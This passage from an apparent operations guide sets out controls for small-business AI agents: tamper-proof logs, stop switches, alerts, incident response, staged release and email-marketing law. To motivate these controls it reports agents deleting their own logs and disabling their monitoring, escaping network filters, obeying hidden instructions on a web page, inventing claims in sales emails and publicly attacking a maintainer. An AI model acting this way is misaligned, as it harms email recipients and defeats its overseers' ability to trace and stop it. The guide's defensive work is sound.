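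A separate program with its own read-only account should therefore look up the order in the ledger and check that it has exactly one invoice for the right amount. The program should also check which addresses the mail server accepted the email for. Acceptance doesn't prove that the customer received it. A rejection can arrive minutes later, so the program should check again the next day.

If the ledger does not respond, the program should mark the result "unknown" instead of "failed". An agent that treats an unknown result as a failure may create the invoice a second time.

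### Keeping logs and the stop control out of reach

According to IMDA, OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. Many people first react to a misbehaving program by restarting the computer, which here would destroy the evidence. IMDA recommends redirecting the logs to a permanent folder, but an agent may be able to delete files there as well. The Codex agent that started 826 subtasks deleted most of its own logs, and *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* (Moon, 2026) reports that other agents switched off the system monitoring them. An agent could also delete a log simply to free disk space, without trying to hide anything.

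The policy engine, the proxy and the mail server should each send their log entries to a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. That machine accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry can also include a hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Anyone who controls the log machine could recalculate the whole chain, so the machine should email the latest hash to the head of accounts every evening.

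The stop control also needs to be separate from the agent. Summer Yue typed her stop messages to the agent, and it kept deleting her emails. For the wholesale company, the best place for a switch is the intermediary that adds the real keys, because refusing all requests there cuts off both the model and the tools. The switch must also freeze the mail server's queue, because cutting off the model does not stop emails the agent has already handed over.

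If the log machine or the stop switch fails, the intermediary should refuse requests until the failed part works again. This will delay some invoices, which is a minor problem, but an agent that keeps working without a log or a stop switch can do damage that nobody can trace or stop.

### How much damage a delay allows

The number of wrong actions depends on how fast the agent acts and how long people take to react:

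exposure = rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

Suppose the outreach agent starts sending 20 unwanted emails a minute. Somebody notices after 15 minutes and stops it 10 minutes later. The exposure is 20 × (15 + 10) = 500 emails. If the mail server had an automatic limit of 50 emails an hour, the agent would reach it in two and a half minutes, and the exposure would be 50 emails.

The limit of 50 emails an hour has to apply to any 60-minute period. If the count restarts on the hour, an agent that develops a fault at 9:50 can send 50 emails before 10:00 and another 50 just after. The outreach agent normally sends 1,500 emails a week, or about 38 an hour over 40 hours, so the limit leaves some room if the agent spreads its work over the day.

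An hourly limit is much weaker when nobody is watching. With a limit of 50 emails an hour, the agent could still send 3,100 in the 62 hours between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning. The mail server should therefore refuse the agent's messages outside working hours. A daily limit of 400 would also catch a fault that stays just below the hourly limit for a whole day and evening.

### How fast organisations notice

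The public evidence consists of individual cases, many of them from OpenAI, which has disclosed several failures of agents in its own research systems. In July 2026 some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, because its monitoring had not alerted the staff running the test, according to Fortune (2026). An internal service that the agents had used to reach the internet had gone down on 4 July. OpenAI began treating the outage as a security incident the next day, but that evidently did not reveal everything the agents had done.

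In another case, agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A dormant website has few visitors who might complain. Complaints can also go unnoticed in a mailbox that nobody reads, so the company should make sure a person sees replies to both agents' emails.

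By September OpenAI was noticing problems much faster. An agent in training used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

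At 20 emails a minute, the agent would send 3,240 emails during a 162-minute delay. If somebody had stopped it immediately after acknowledging the alert, it would have sent about 300. A working stop control would therefore have prevented far more emails than faster detection.

OpenAI also has far more monitoring staff and equipment than a wholesaler. Amazon overspent for five months without noticing, which may be closer to what happens when an agent does nothing dramatic.

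### Choosing alerts

An alert is useful only if somebody reads it and knows what to do. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the outreach agent's 1,500 weekly emails, staff will have 15 false alarms to check each week, which takes two and a half hours at ten minutes each. They will probably soon ignore the alerts, much as they stop reading approval requests. The company should phone people only about events that justify interrupting them.

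| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An email leaves for an address that the policy engine did not approve | Stop the agent, then call |
| The agent's rules or logs change without an approved update | Stop the agent, then call |
| The agent reaches its hourly email limit | Pause its sending, then call |
| The log receives no entries for 15 minutes during a task | Pause the agent, then call |
| Opt-outs or staff corrections rise above their usual range | Include in the next morning's review |

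This table omits refused emails to strangers because the policy engine has blocked them, and three refusals in a row already stop the task. An email to a stranger that gets past the engine is much more serious because it means a control has failed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains a good rule for doubtful cases. The safety, security and research teams receive the most serious alerts and are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Without such a rule, the agent may continue sending while the person on call investigates. The wholesale company could set the limit at ten minutes.

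A second model can check for problems that simple counts miss. In an account of its work on models for long tasks, OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring in its research systems at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. A similar share for the invoicing agent would come to about €4 a day. The monitor needs its own budget so that it keeps running if the agent uses up its allowance.

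### Measuring the time to stop

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release. One of these is a central system that tracks the models running in its research and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the stopping time as at most 35 seconds, counted from the decision to intervene. An agent sending 20 emails a minute could send up to about 12 in that time. An operator has to add the time needed to notice a problem and decide to intervene.

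OpenAI's stop takes effect in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the stop can take up to 35 seconds because servers briefly store the result of their last permission check. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay. A small operator can face a longer one, because some services keep accepting an access token for an hour after the operator has cancelled the account behind it.

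The company can measure its own stopping time with a copy of the outreach agent that sends a harmless email to a company mailbox every three seconds. One employee starts the copy without warning the person on call, and the mail server records when the first and last emails arrive. The company's figures below are invented.

| Minutes after the first wrong action | OpenAI, 20 September | Company's drill |
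|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12 | 4 |
| A person acknowledges it | 15 | 9 |
| Somebody uses the switch | Not published | 15 |
| The last action | About 162 | 16 |

In this drill, the person on call took six minutes to decide to use the switch, which then took one minute to work. A written rule to stop first and investigate afterwards could save five minutes, while a faster switch would hardly help. The company should test the automatic stop separately from the manual one, and plan for the slowest result instead of the average.

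### An incident from halt to repair

The closest official guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents (which the US government calls "super intelligence"), but says the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. A small company can use the five stages as a checklist but has to work out the details itself.

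Suppose the outreach agent reads a prospect's web page on a Thursday. Hidden text on the page says that unanswered emails have usually been lost and should be resent at once, and the agent saves this as a note. The following Tuesday, it starts sending follow-ups to everyone who has not replied, at 20 a minute. Each is an approved message to a company on the approved list, and no code yet enforces the waiting time between follow-ups. The mail server stops the agent after 50 emails and calls the sales manager.

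She halts the agent with the switch, which blocks its requests and freezes the mail queue. She leaves the virtual machine running, because shutting it down would erase its working memory, and she does not ask the agent to clean up.

She then **revokes the agent's keys and login tokens**, before anyone knows whether they have been stolen. IMDA recommends replacing keys immediately after any abnormal behaviour, or when a security flaw becomes public or a skill proves malicious. In the coding-assistant intrusion that Mandiant investigated, switching off the first employee's computer would have left the stolen tokens valid and the poisoned package in place.

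**Preserving evidence.** A technician takes a snapshot of the whole virtual machine, including its working memory, and copies the agent's notes, scheduled jobs and logs. NIST, NSA and CISA list collecting evidence before shutdown, though they place both in the same stage. If the agent is still emailing strangers, stopping it should come first. Little evidence is lost by doing so if a log is kept on another machine.

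**Finding the affected records.** The search has to start from the cause, which may be much older than the alert. The log shows that the agent saved the note on Thursday, so the technician has to check the roughly 900 emails sent since then, as well as the 50 that raised the alarm. The technician also compares the mail server's list of messages with the log. An email that appears only on the server's list means the agent found a way to send without passing through the policy engine.

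The sales manager undoes what can be undone by deleting the follow-ups the agent has scheduled and correcting its entries in the sales database. Nobody can recall the 50 emails. If the invoicing agent had sent wrong invoices, the accounts team would cancel them with credit notes instead of deleting them, so that the ledger recorded both the mistake and the correction.

**Notifying those affected.** If the agent sends a follow-up email too early, a second email apologising for it may annoy recipients more than the first, so the sales manager might reasonably write only to people who complain. A customer whose invoices went to a stranger needs to know what the stranger received, when, and whom to call. If a breach involves personal data, EU law generally requires the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely.

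Someone should decide within a day whether to disclose an incident. Unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about the agents on the German wiki for weeks, but the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI has since begun a process for reporting safety issues internally, in which any employee can propose an incident for publication and a safety group decides if people disagree (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In a small company, the agent's owner may be embarrassed by the mistake, so a second person should share the decision.

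It is less clear who must act when the fault lies with a supplier. The NIST bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists dividing responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work, along with updating NIST's general guide to security incidents. Until those responsibilities are settled, the company should include an emergency contact and a duty to report incidents in its supplier contracts.

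### Why a restart can bring the fault back

Restarting an agent clears its current conversation, but the cause of the problem may be outside that conversation. If the sales manager restarted the outreach agent, it would read the same note and send the next 50 emails.

| Where the cause survives | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Memory or instruction files | Restore the last approved version from before the first bad note |
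| Scheduled jobs | Delete them all and recreate only the approved ones |
| The sales database | Search for text that the agent wrote there and will read again |
| The mailbox or web page | Quarantine the message; block the page |
| A skill or connector | Return to a version that has passed its checks |
| Connected services | Remove unknown tokens, forwarding rules and user accounts |

The company needs a backup of the agent's memory from Wednesday or earlier, before Thursday's note. A backup from the following Monday evening predates the first unwanted email but already contains the note.

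The sales database is the easiest place to overlook. If the agent has copied the hidden instruction into a prospect's record, even a clean agent will find it there and may save it again.

The company therefore builds a new virtual machine from its approved installation files and pinned versions, and issues new keys. It keeps the old machine disconnected as evidence. Repairing the old machine would be quicker, but nobody could be sure they had found every change.

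The repair must also remove the weakness. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. The wholesale company writes code to enforce a minimum wait of seven days between follow-ups and adds the malicious page to its test cases. OpenAI also turned observed failures into tests and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in actual use.

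When the agent restarts, the sales manager approves each of its first 60 emails, and the hourly limit falls from 50 to ten. If all 60 are right, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 are wrong, since 0.95^60 is just under 0.05. She can then return to approving a weekly plan while continuing to check a sample, although 60 emails are too few to rule out rare errors. If the agent makes the same mistake again, she approves every email until somebody finds the cause.

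### Who is on call and who may restart

IMDA advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long, especially if it can run commands or access accounts. A wholesaler can't staff a night shift, so the simplest solution is to run the agents only when somebody is on call. The sales manager covers the outreach agent, the head of accounts covers the invoicing agent, and the office manager stands in for both. If nobody acknowledges an alert within ten minutes, the software stops the agent.

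Any employee may stop an agent without asking first. A needless stop usually delays work by a few hours, and people who fear blame will hesitate. Restarting requires both the agent's owner and a colleague who has read the incident notes, because the owner may have approved the rule that caused the problem and may be too quick to consider it solved.

Invoicing has to continue while the agent is off, but sales emails can wait. The tool that turns an order number into an invoice runs without the model, so a clerk can use it by hand through a separate account.

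How often to rehearse is a matter of judgement. Stan reports that California's governor ordered officials in September to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works, but the order does not cover a wholesaler's agents. A monthly test of the switch takes ten minutes, and the company should repeat it after any change to the intermediary or mail server. Once a quarter, staff can plant a harmless false note in a copy of an agent and rehearse the whole incident, including the rebuild. The deputy should lead every second rehearsal without the owner's help, using printed instructions because the company's computers may be involved in a real incident.

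## An operating routine for an invoicing agent

The routine below combines the controls described so far on a single job. Ordinary code calculates every amount, and the agent handles what code can't, such as customers' questions and complaints, and payments without a reference. The company's figures are again invented.

### One invoice from order to credit note

Suppose Keller Foods orders 40 crates of tomatoes at €17.50 each. The warehouse has only 38 and ships those. The signed delivery note, which the warehouse scans into the order database, shows 38. The code therefore bills 38 × €17.50 = €665 plus 20% tax, or €798. If it had used the order alone, it would have billed €840.

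Keller pays the €798 two weeks later, but from its parent company's account and without an invoice number. Keller then writes that two crates arrived broken. The head of accounts approves a credit note for €42, which brings the final price to €756.

| Step | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Code reads it; the agent asks the sales team about unclear notes | Somebody entered the order twice or has cancelled it |
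| Price | Code, from the price list and a table of dated discounts | A discount has expired |
| Tax | Code; the head of accounts decides unusual cases | The customer has moved abroad, or the rate has changed |
| Issue | Code bills the delivered quantity and sends the invoice to the address on file | Wrong quantity, a second invoice or an altered document |
| Payment matching | Code matches exact payments; the agent suggests a match for the others and the bookkeeper confirms it | The payment goes to the wrong invoice |
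| Reminder | Code decides when one is due; the agent writes it and answers replies | The customer has already paid |
| Credit note | The agent collects the facts, the head of accounts decides and the bookkeeper posts it | Nobody with authority approved it |

The agent has the most chances to make a mistake after the invoice goes out. If it skips a line while matching a long list of payments, it may assign every later payment to the wrong invoice. *Staying on Task* (2026) describes this risk for an agent working through 20,000 invoice lines, and points out that no one can tell from the final result alone what went wrong. The company therefore gives the agent one payment per task.

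Credit notes need approval, and even strong models can be wrong about who has approved what. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 mistook a program director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An invoicing agent could similarly mistake a driver's note about broken crates for approval of a refund. The bookkeeper should therefore post a credit note only if the head of accounts has approved it in the approval system, regardless of the agent's summary.

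### How well agents keep books

The best-known test of agents in bookkeeping is AccountingBench, which the research company Penrose published in 2025. Models had to close a real software company's books month by month, using a year of its financial data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the results. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's, but later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded a transaction before understanding the source data, then struggled to correct it.

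Those scores are old, and newer models do much better on accounting tasks. APEX-Accounting, a test from the AI data company Mercor, gives an agent a made-up company's month-end files and accounting software, with a short request such as reconciling an account. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. By November Gemini 4 Argon had reached 71.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, closely followed by Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Mercor had cut the test from 160 tasks to 100 between those dates, which may explain part of the increase.

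On simpler work, models already outperform people. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 licensed accountants simplified versions of four such tasks. They scored about 37% on average, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. The conditions were hard for the accountants, who had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company, and one overlooked number could ruin a score.

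For an operator, consistency matters more than the average score. In July, no model completed more than 2.6% of the APEX-Accounting tasks perfectly in all eight attempts. The test's makers had picked tasks that earlier models did badly on, so agents should do much better on routine invoices. But in November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concluded that agents could not reliably close the books.

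Mistakes that carry forward remain a problem too. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, errors specific to long sessions made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The largest group of these errors was early mistakes that affected later results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) adds that the results can then agree with one another and still be wrong. The wholesale company therefore has to check the agent's work against records the agent didn't produce, such as delivery notes and bank statements, often enough that a mistake in March can't distort April's results.

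Fixed rules are better than agents at many of these comparisons. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated a year of books for fictional Brazilian companies and planted errors such as duplicate entries and false totals. In their first study, the agents had a tool that ran a set of fixed checks, yet the better of the two main agents found only 58% of the errors that these checks could detect. Running the checks automatically caught such errors in 28 of 30 companies. The agents could also read a file that revealed which kinds of error to look for, so their results probably overstate their ability.

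On clean documents, a stronger set of rules alone cost an average of R$108 per company in fines and false alarms, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent. The gap nearly closed when the scans were poor. In a further round, the cheapest arrangement used a model only to transcribe the scanned pages and used the rules for the checking. Theodoro and Theodoro call that round exploratory because one of their quality checks failed. The rules also had an advantage because the errors came from a fixed list.

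However, rules can fail completely on an unfamiliar format. When delivery stamps gave the month as a word, the rules missed all 15 late or early entries that depended on those stamps, and the agent found them all. A check should therefore return "correct", "wrong" or "could not read". The company sends the unreadable cases to the agent or a person instead of letting them pass.

### Accounting controls that carry over

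Accountants developed their controls for people who make mistakes or steal. The same controls work for agents because comparing records and restricting access doesn't require anyone to know why an entry is wrong.

**Separation of duties** means that nobody can carry out a whole transaction alone. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, the ledger and payments can undo this by combining these functions in one account. *AccountAgent* (2026), a design for an accounting assistant, uses access rights to prevent any role from both recording and approving a transaction. At the wholesale company, the sales team enters orders, the warehouse confirms deliveries, the agent issues invoices, and the bookkeeper posts payments and credit notes. If the agent could also post credit notes, it could cancel a wrong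 invoice without anyone noticing the mistake.

**Matching** compares the order, the delivery note and the invoice, as in Keller's case. Code should link them by number. In *FinBalance* (2026), a test of reconciling accounts from several documents, models often failed to link the right documents, and changing the instructions helped little.

**Control totals** show whether everything that left the warehouse also reached the ledger. Suppose the warehouse ships 80 deliveries worth €67,200 on Monday, and the ledger shows 80 invoices worth €67,200. The agent may still have missed delivery 9114 and billed delivery 9120 twice, if both were worth the same. Comparing the sums of the delivery numbers would reveal this, because the ledger's sum would be six too high. Software can also compare the two lists line by line, but a person can check the three totals in a minute, even if the software is faulty.

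A correct total doesn't prove that every entry is correct, since errors can cancel out. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, Kurkiewicz (2026) had an openly available model prepare a small British company's quarterly tax return from 59 transactions. The model took 68 minutes, cost $2.73 and came within 7 pence of the correct net tax. Kurkiewicz sensibly also scored six details of each transaction. The test covered one quarter of one company's books, and people had already found the invoices and written notes on anything unclear.

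**Duplicate checks** matter most after a technical failure. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulated small payments by agents, using failure rates from a real payment service. About a fifth of the payments failed, and agents retried 70% of those. In 65% of the retries, the agent used a new identifier and paid twice. A duplicate check flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which this had happened by accident. The invoicing tool should check for an existing invoice by delivery number instead of order number, because an order that ships in two parts should have two invoices.

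The same checks flagged only 3% of cases in which a genuine seller overcharged, because honest prices varied just as much. Checking whether an amount looks normal would therefore miss most wrong prices, so the wholesale company should compare each price with the agreed price list.

**Changed bank details** need confirmation through a second channel. In a test in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an agent was emailed a request to change a bank account and entered the new number in the company's records without checking who had sent it. *A2AS* (2025) describes how hidden text in an invoice could produce the same result, and suggests that a person confirm every bank account. If Keller asks for its €42 refund to go to a new account, the bookkeeper calls the phone number in Keller's contract, because a number in the email could belong to a thief.

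### What the four risks look like in invoicing

**A reminder to a customer who has paid.** Keller's payment arrived without an invoice number, so the ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid. The policy engine checks for payment before each reminder, but it finds none recorded against this invoice and allows the reminder. Without further checks, the company will first notice the mistake when the customer sends an annoyed reply, even though an unmatched payment of exactly €798 was visible earlier. The code should hold a reminder if any unmatched payment equals the amount due or comes from an account that has paid for this customer before. The bookkeeper should also clear unmatched payments each morning before any reminders go out.

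If a connector copies invoices, the first sign is a refused message in the mail server's log, since the server accepts only addresses that the policy engine has approved. A skill that changes the bank details on invoices is much more dangerous because the invoices still go to the right customers. The first sign might be that payments stop arriving. With 14-day payment terms, the company could by then have sent ten working days of invoices, worth €672,000, with a thief's account number on them.

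The control is a program that reads each finished invoice just before the mail server sends it. It compares the account number with a stored copy that neither the agent nor the layout skill can edit. If the invoice has a scannable payment code, the program has to read that too, because its account number can differ from the one in the text. The agent should not do this check itself. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a test in which a tampered skill gives an agent false reasons to ignore mismatched bank details.

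**An expired discount.** Suppose restaurants received 5% off until 31 August, and the agent has noted in its memory that Hartmann Catering gets 5%. If the invoicing tool accepts discounts from the agent, the agent may keep granting this one in September. If this affected a quarter of its sales, the company would lose €840 a day. The first sign would be that the daily total of discounts doesn't fall to almost nothing in early September, as it should. To prevent the mistake, the tool takes discounts only from a table with start and end dates, and the agent cannot enter a discount. The company also has to decide whether the order date or the delivery date counts, because a customer who ordered on 30 August may expect the discount on a delivery in September.

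**A loop over one unreadable record.** A damaged scan of a delivery note could keep the agent trying for hours, much as a single corrupted value led to the $50,000 cloud bill. The first sign is the circuit breaker's message after the third failure. The runtime then marks the delivery as blocked, which puts it on the next morning's list of deliveries without an invoice. The runtime has to do this because an agent that reaches its limit may not report anything. In the first study by Theodoro and Theodoro, agents in 38% to 42% of runs used all 60 tool calls without reporting an error.

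### Releasing the agent in stages

Before any of this, the company has to write down how it invoices, including the exceptions its staff handle from memory. Barbera (2026) argues in *The AP audit problem starts before the AI* that a company can't audit a process it has never defined. In Keller's case, the bookkeeper may know about the parent company's account even though no one has recorded it.

The company also tests whether outsiders can misuse the agent. It can buy or download tools that automate this, but a clean result is weak evidence that the agent is secure. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such tools on ten real agent applications, including an email assistant and a banking assistant. The tools' verified success rates were between 21.0% and 25.4%, and together they succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios. When a tool finds nothing, its attacks may have been too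 weak or may never have reached the agent.

The agent then goes through four stages. After a serious error, it doesn't move up a stage until somebody has found and removed the cause. An error is serious if the agent showed one customer's data to another, sent an invoice with the wrong bank details or billed for goods that never left the warehouse.

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving up | Review time |
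|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Prepares every invoice on a copy of the system while staff work as before | At most 10 mistakes in a full month of about 1,700 invoices | 2 hours a week |
| Draft only | Drafts 100 invoices a week for a person to check and send | At most 3 corrections in 300 drafts | 5 hours a week |
| Small amounts | Sends invoices under €500 to known customers; staff issue the rest | Fewer than 5 mistakes in 200 random invoices; daily totals explained within one working day | 10 hours in the month |
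| Wider | Sends invoices under €5,000 within the limits of its mandate | None | As in the routine below |

In the first stage, software compares the agent's invoices with those staff issued, so a person has to look only at the differences. Because staff can be wrong too, that person should check each difference against the order and the delivery note before counting it as the agent's mistake. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of making ten or fewer mistakes in 1,700 invoices.

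The limit of three corrections in 300 drafts also allows for bad luck. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.5% of invoices passes about 93% of the time, while one with a 3% error rate passes about 2% of the time. If the test required 300 perfect drafts, the agent with the 0.5% error rate would fail more than three times out of four.

The first three stages together take about three months and 34 hours of review. The month of observation should include a month-end, when orders are most complicated. The same conditions apply to reminders and replies to customers, which the agent also drafts before it may send them.

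The agent can move down as well:

- After a serious error, it returns to drafts immediately.
- If the monthly sample contains five or more mistakes and a second batch confirms the problem, it goes down one stage.
- If nobody can explain a difference in the daily totals within one working day, it stops issuing invoices until somebody can.
- If the circuit breaker stops it twice in a week for different reasons, it returns to drafts for a week.

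Each new model observes for one week while the old one continues to work, because repeating all the stages every time would keep the agent out of use for much of the year. The new model replaces the old one if it passes the usual test cases and makes at most four mistakes in 400 invoices, none of them serious. A model with a 3% error rate would meet that limit less than 1% of the time.

### The routine and its hours

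The hours below assume 22 working days, or 4.4 weeks, in a month.

| When | What happens | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The head of accounts describes the process and writes the mandate. A technician sets up the controls and tests that forbidden actions fail. The agent goes through the release stages. | 40 once, plus 34 for the release stages |
| At each action | Code matches the order, delivery and invoice, and checks for duplicates, bank details and recipients. The office manager approves about 40 invoices a week. The bookkeeper handles about 30 unclear payments, later payment dates and credit notes, at four minutes each. | 17.6 |
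| Daily | The bookkeeper compares the control totals, clears unmatched payments before reminders go out, and reads the list of blocked deliveries. | 5.5 |
| Weekly | The head of accounts reads the test results, the changes to the agent's memory and the cost per invoice. | 3.3 |
| Monthly | The bookkeeper checks 200 random invoices. The head of accounts restores the approved memory, checks the discount and tax tables, and tests the stop switch. | 11.5 |
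| After any change | A technician tries out the new version, runs the test cases and asks the owner to approve it. Two changes a month take two hours each. | 4 |
| Quarterly | Staff rehearse an incident and recalculate the spending caps, which takes six hours in total. | 2 |
| **Total after launch** | | **43.9** |

The total comes to about ten hours a week. The office manager approves invoices and the bookkeeper checks the random sample, so nobody checks their own approvals. If either of them is ill, the head of accounts should take over their task so that one person doesn't do both.

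If the company used only the fixed invoicing tool, staff would still spend 23.1 of these hours a month approving large invoices, matching unclear payments and comparing the daily totals. The other 20.8 hours are needed mainly because of the agent. Its model costs of €440 a month would pay for about another 15 hours of work at €30 an hour.

The agent therefore has to save at least 36 hours a month, or about eight a week, before the company gains anything. In the first year it has to save nine or ten hours a week to make up for the preparation time as well. Since the fixed tool already creates the invoices, the savings have to come from answering customers, chasing late payments and sorting out unclear ones. If staff spend only five hours a week on those tasks, the company should use the fixed tool without the agent.

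## An operating routine for an outreach agent

The outreach agent's mistakes are harder to correct than the invoicing agent's because it writes to people who have never heard of the company. If the invoicing agent bills a customer wrongly, the company can issue a credit note, and most customers will be patient because they already know the company. The people the outreach agent emails have no such reason to be patient, they can publish whatever it sends them, and the company can't take the email back.

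### Agents that wrote to strangers

In AI Village, a long-running experiment, the non-profit Sage gives a group of agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal. In autumn 2025, one agent built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Four Claude models promoted it to charities and later promoted a puzzle game to journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* counts about 300 attempted emails in two weeks, most of which contained errors or made-up details. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

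The false claims grew in stages. The charity Heifer International politely turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it. In later emails, the agents said that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that it had tested the loading speed, and eventually that it was using the tool around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 made that last claim while its notes still recorded the rejection. In the game campaign, most of the agents began truthfully but started inventing things after five to ten emails, and one made up testimonials from teachers.

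That "most" is the closest thing to a measured rate of false claims, but an operator can't use it to predict their own agent's rate. Tekofsky gives no exact share, the models are more than a year old, and nobody had given them a list of facts to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful emails in the same experiment. The wholesale company will have to measure its own agent's rate from drafts.

In December 2025 the Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness, and the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. An act was supposed to count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents instead devised a strict procedure for proving that they had sent each email. They treated one warm reply, from a chair-caning business, as confirmation that the campaign was working. Then Dan Abramov,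 a well-known programmer, told them that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python, told them to stop.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, which carries a notice that it may contain inaccuracies. But one of the most criticised emails, sent to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, can be confirmed in the Village's raw logs. Willison (2025) used the logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* to show that Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change, which reveals the author's email. Pike was furious. Willison objected less to the agents' mistakes than to the decision to let them email strangers without human review.

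The operators responded by adding an instruction not to send unsolicited email. Willison first thought this was a weaker fix than closing the agents' accounts, then realised that the agents could have opened a browser and registered a new mailbox elsewhere. The wholesale company's agent cannot do that, because it is not allowed to submit forms and the proxy lets email out only through the company's own server.

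Recipients reported more such emails in 2026. In May, *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) noted a sharp increase in promotional emails that AI had customised for each recipient, and called their false personal touch dishonest. In August, *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, by the software maker JayJay, described how two agents had found one comment in a thread of more than a thousand, looked up the address behind it and sent sales pitches. Both agents said they were AI. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 PM. Do you know where your AI agent is?* reports six emails from one agent within a minute. These anecdotes show what agents do, but they come from people who are easy to find online, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

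Agents can do worse than annoy people; they can attack them publicly. AI Weirdness also recounts how an agent contributed code to a project that did not accept AI-generated code. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, blocked it, the agent published a blog post that named him and called him prejudiced. Six days later, a person claiming to be its operator came forward and denied asking for the attack. Six days would be far too long for a company to leave an agent's post unanswered.

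### Marketing and disclosure law

The CAN-SPAM Act allows cold sales email in the US under certain conditions, and the FTC, which enforces it, says it makes no exception for email between businesses. Each message needs truthful sender details, an honest subject line, a clear indication that it is an advertisement, a postal address and a way to opt out. The sender must honour an opt-out within ten business days and may not require more than a reply or a visit to one web page. Each unlawful email can cost up to $53,088, so a week of the outreach agent's emails could in theory cost almost $80 million. The company remains responsible if it hires another firm to send the emails, and it should expect no more leniency for using an agent.

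European rules are stricter. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs consent before it sends marketing email to a private individual, unless that person has already bought similar goods from it. Member states decide how far to protect companies, and Germany requires consent for emailing them too. The UK allows unsolicited marketing email to companies, but treats sole traders and some partnerships as individuals. This affects food wholesalers because many cafés and small restaurants are sole traders.

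EU and UK data protection law also applies when an address identifies a person. If the company took the details from a website, it has to explain, in its first message at the latest, who it is, where it got the details and why it is using them. The recipient can object to marketing at any time, and the company must then stop. The agent shouldn't interpret these rules. A lawyer decides once which countries and types of business the company may write to, and ordinary code removes all the others from the list.

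Article 50 of the EU's AI Act adds a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the article now applies. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on it in July, and emailexpert, a trade news site, reports that in one of their examples, an email from an AI agent to a person should carry a notice at the top. According to Conventus Law, an earlier draft required agents to identify themselves wherever contact with a person was reasonably foreseeable. The outreach agent cannot determine whether a person reads an "info@" mailbox, so all its emails need the notice.

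Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that this duty falls on the system's provider. A wholesaler that assembles an agent from open-source parts and runs it under its own name may itself be the provider. Adding one sentence to every email costs less than a court case to settle the question. The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* gives 2 December 2026 as the end of the transitional period for systems on the market before August.

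### How few complaints a sender can afford

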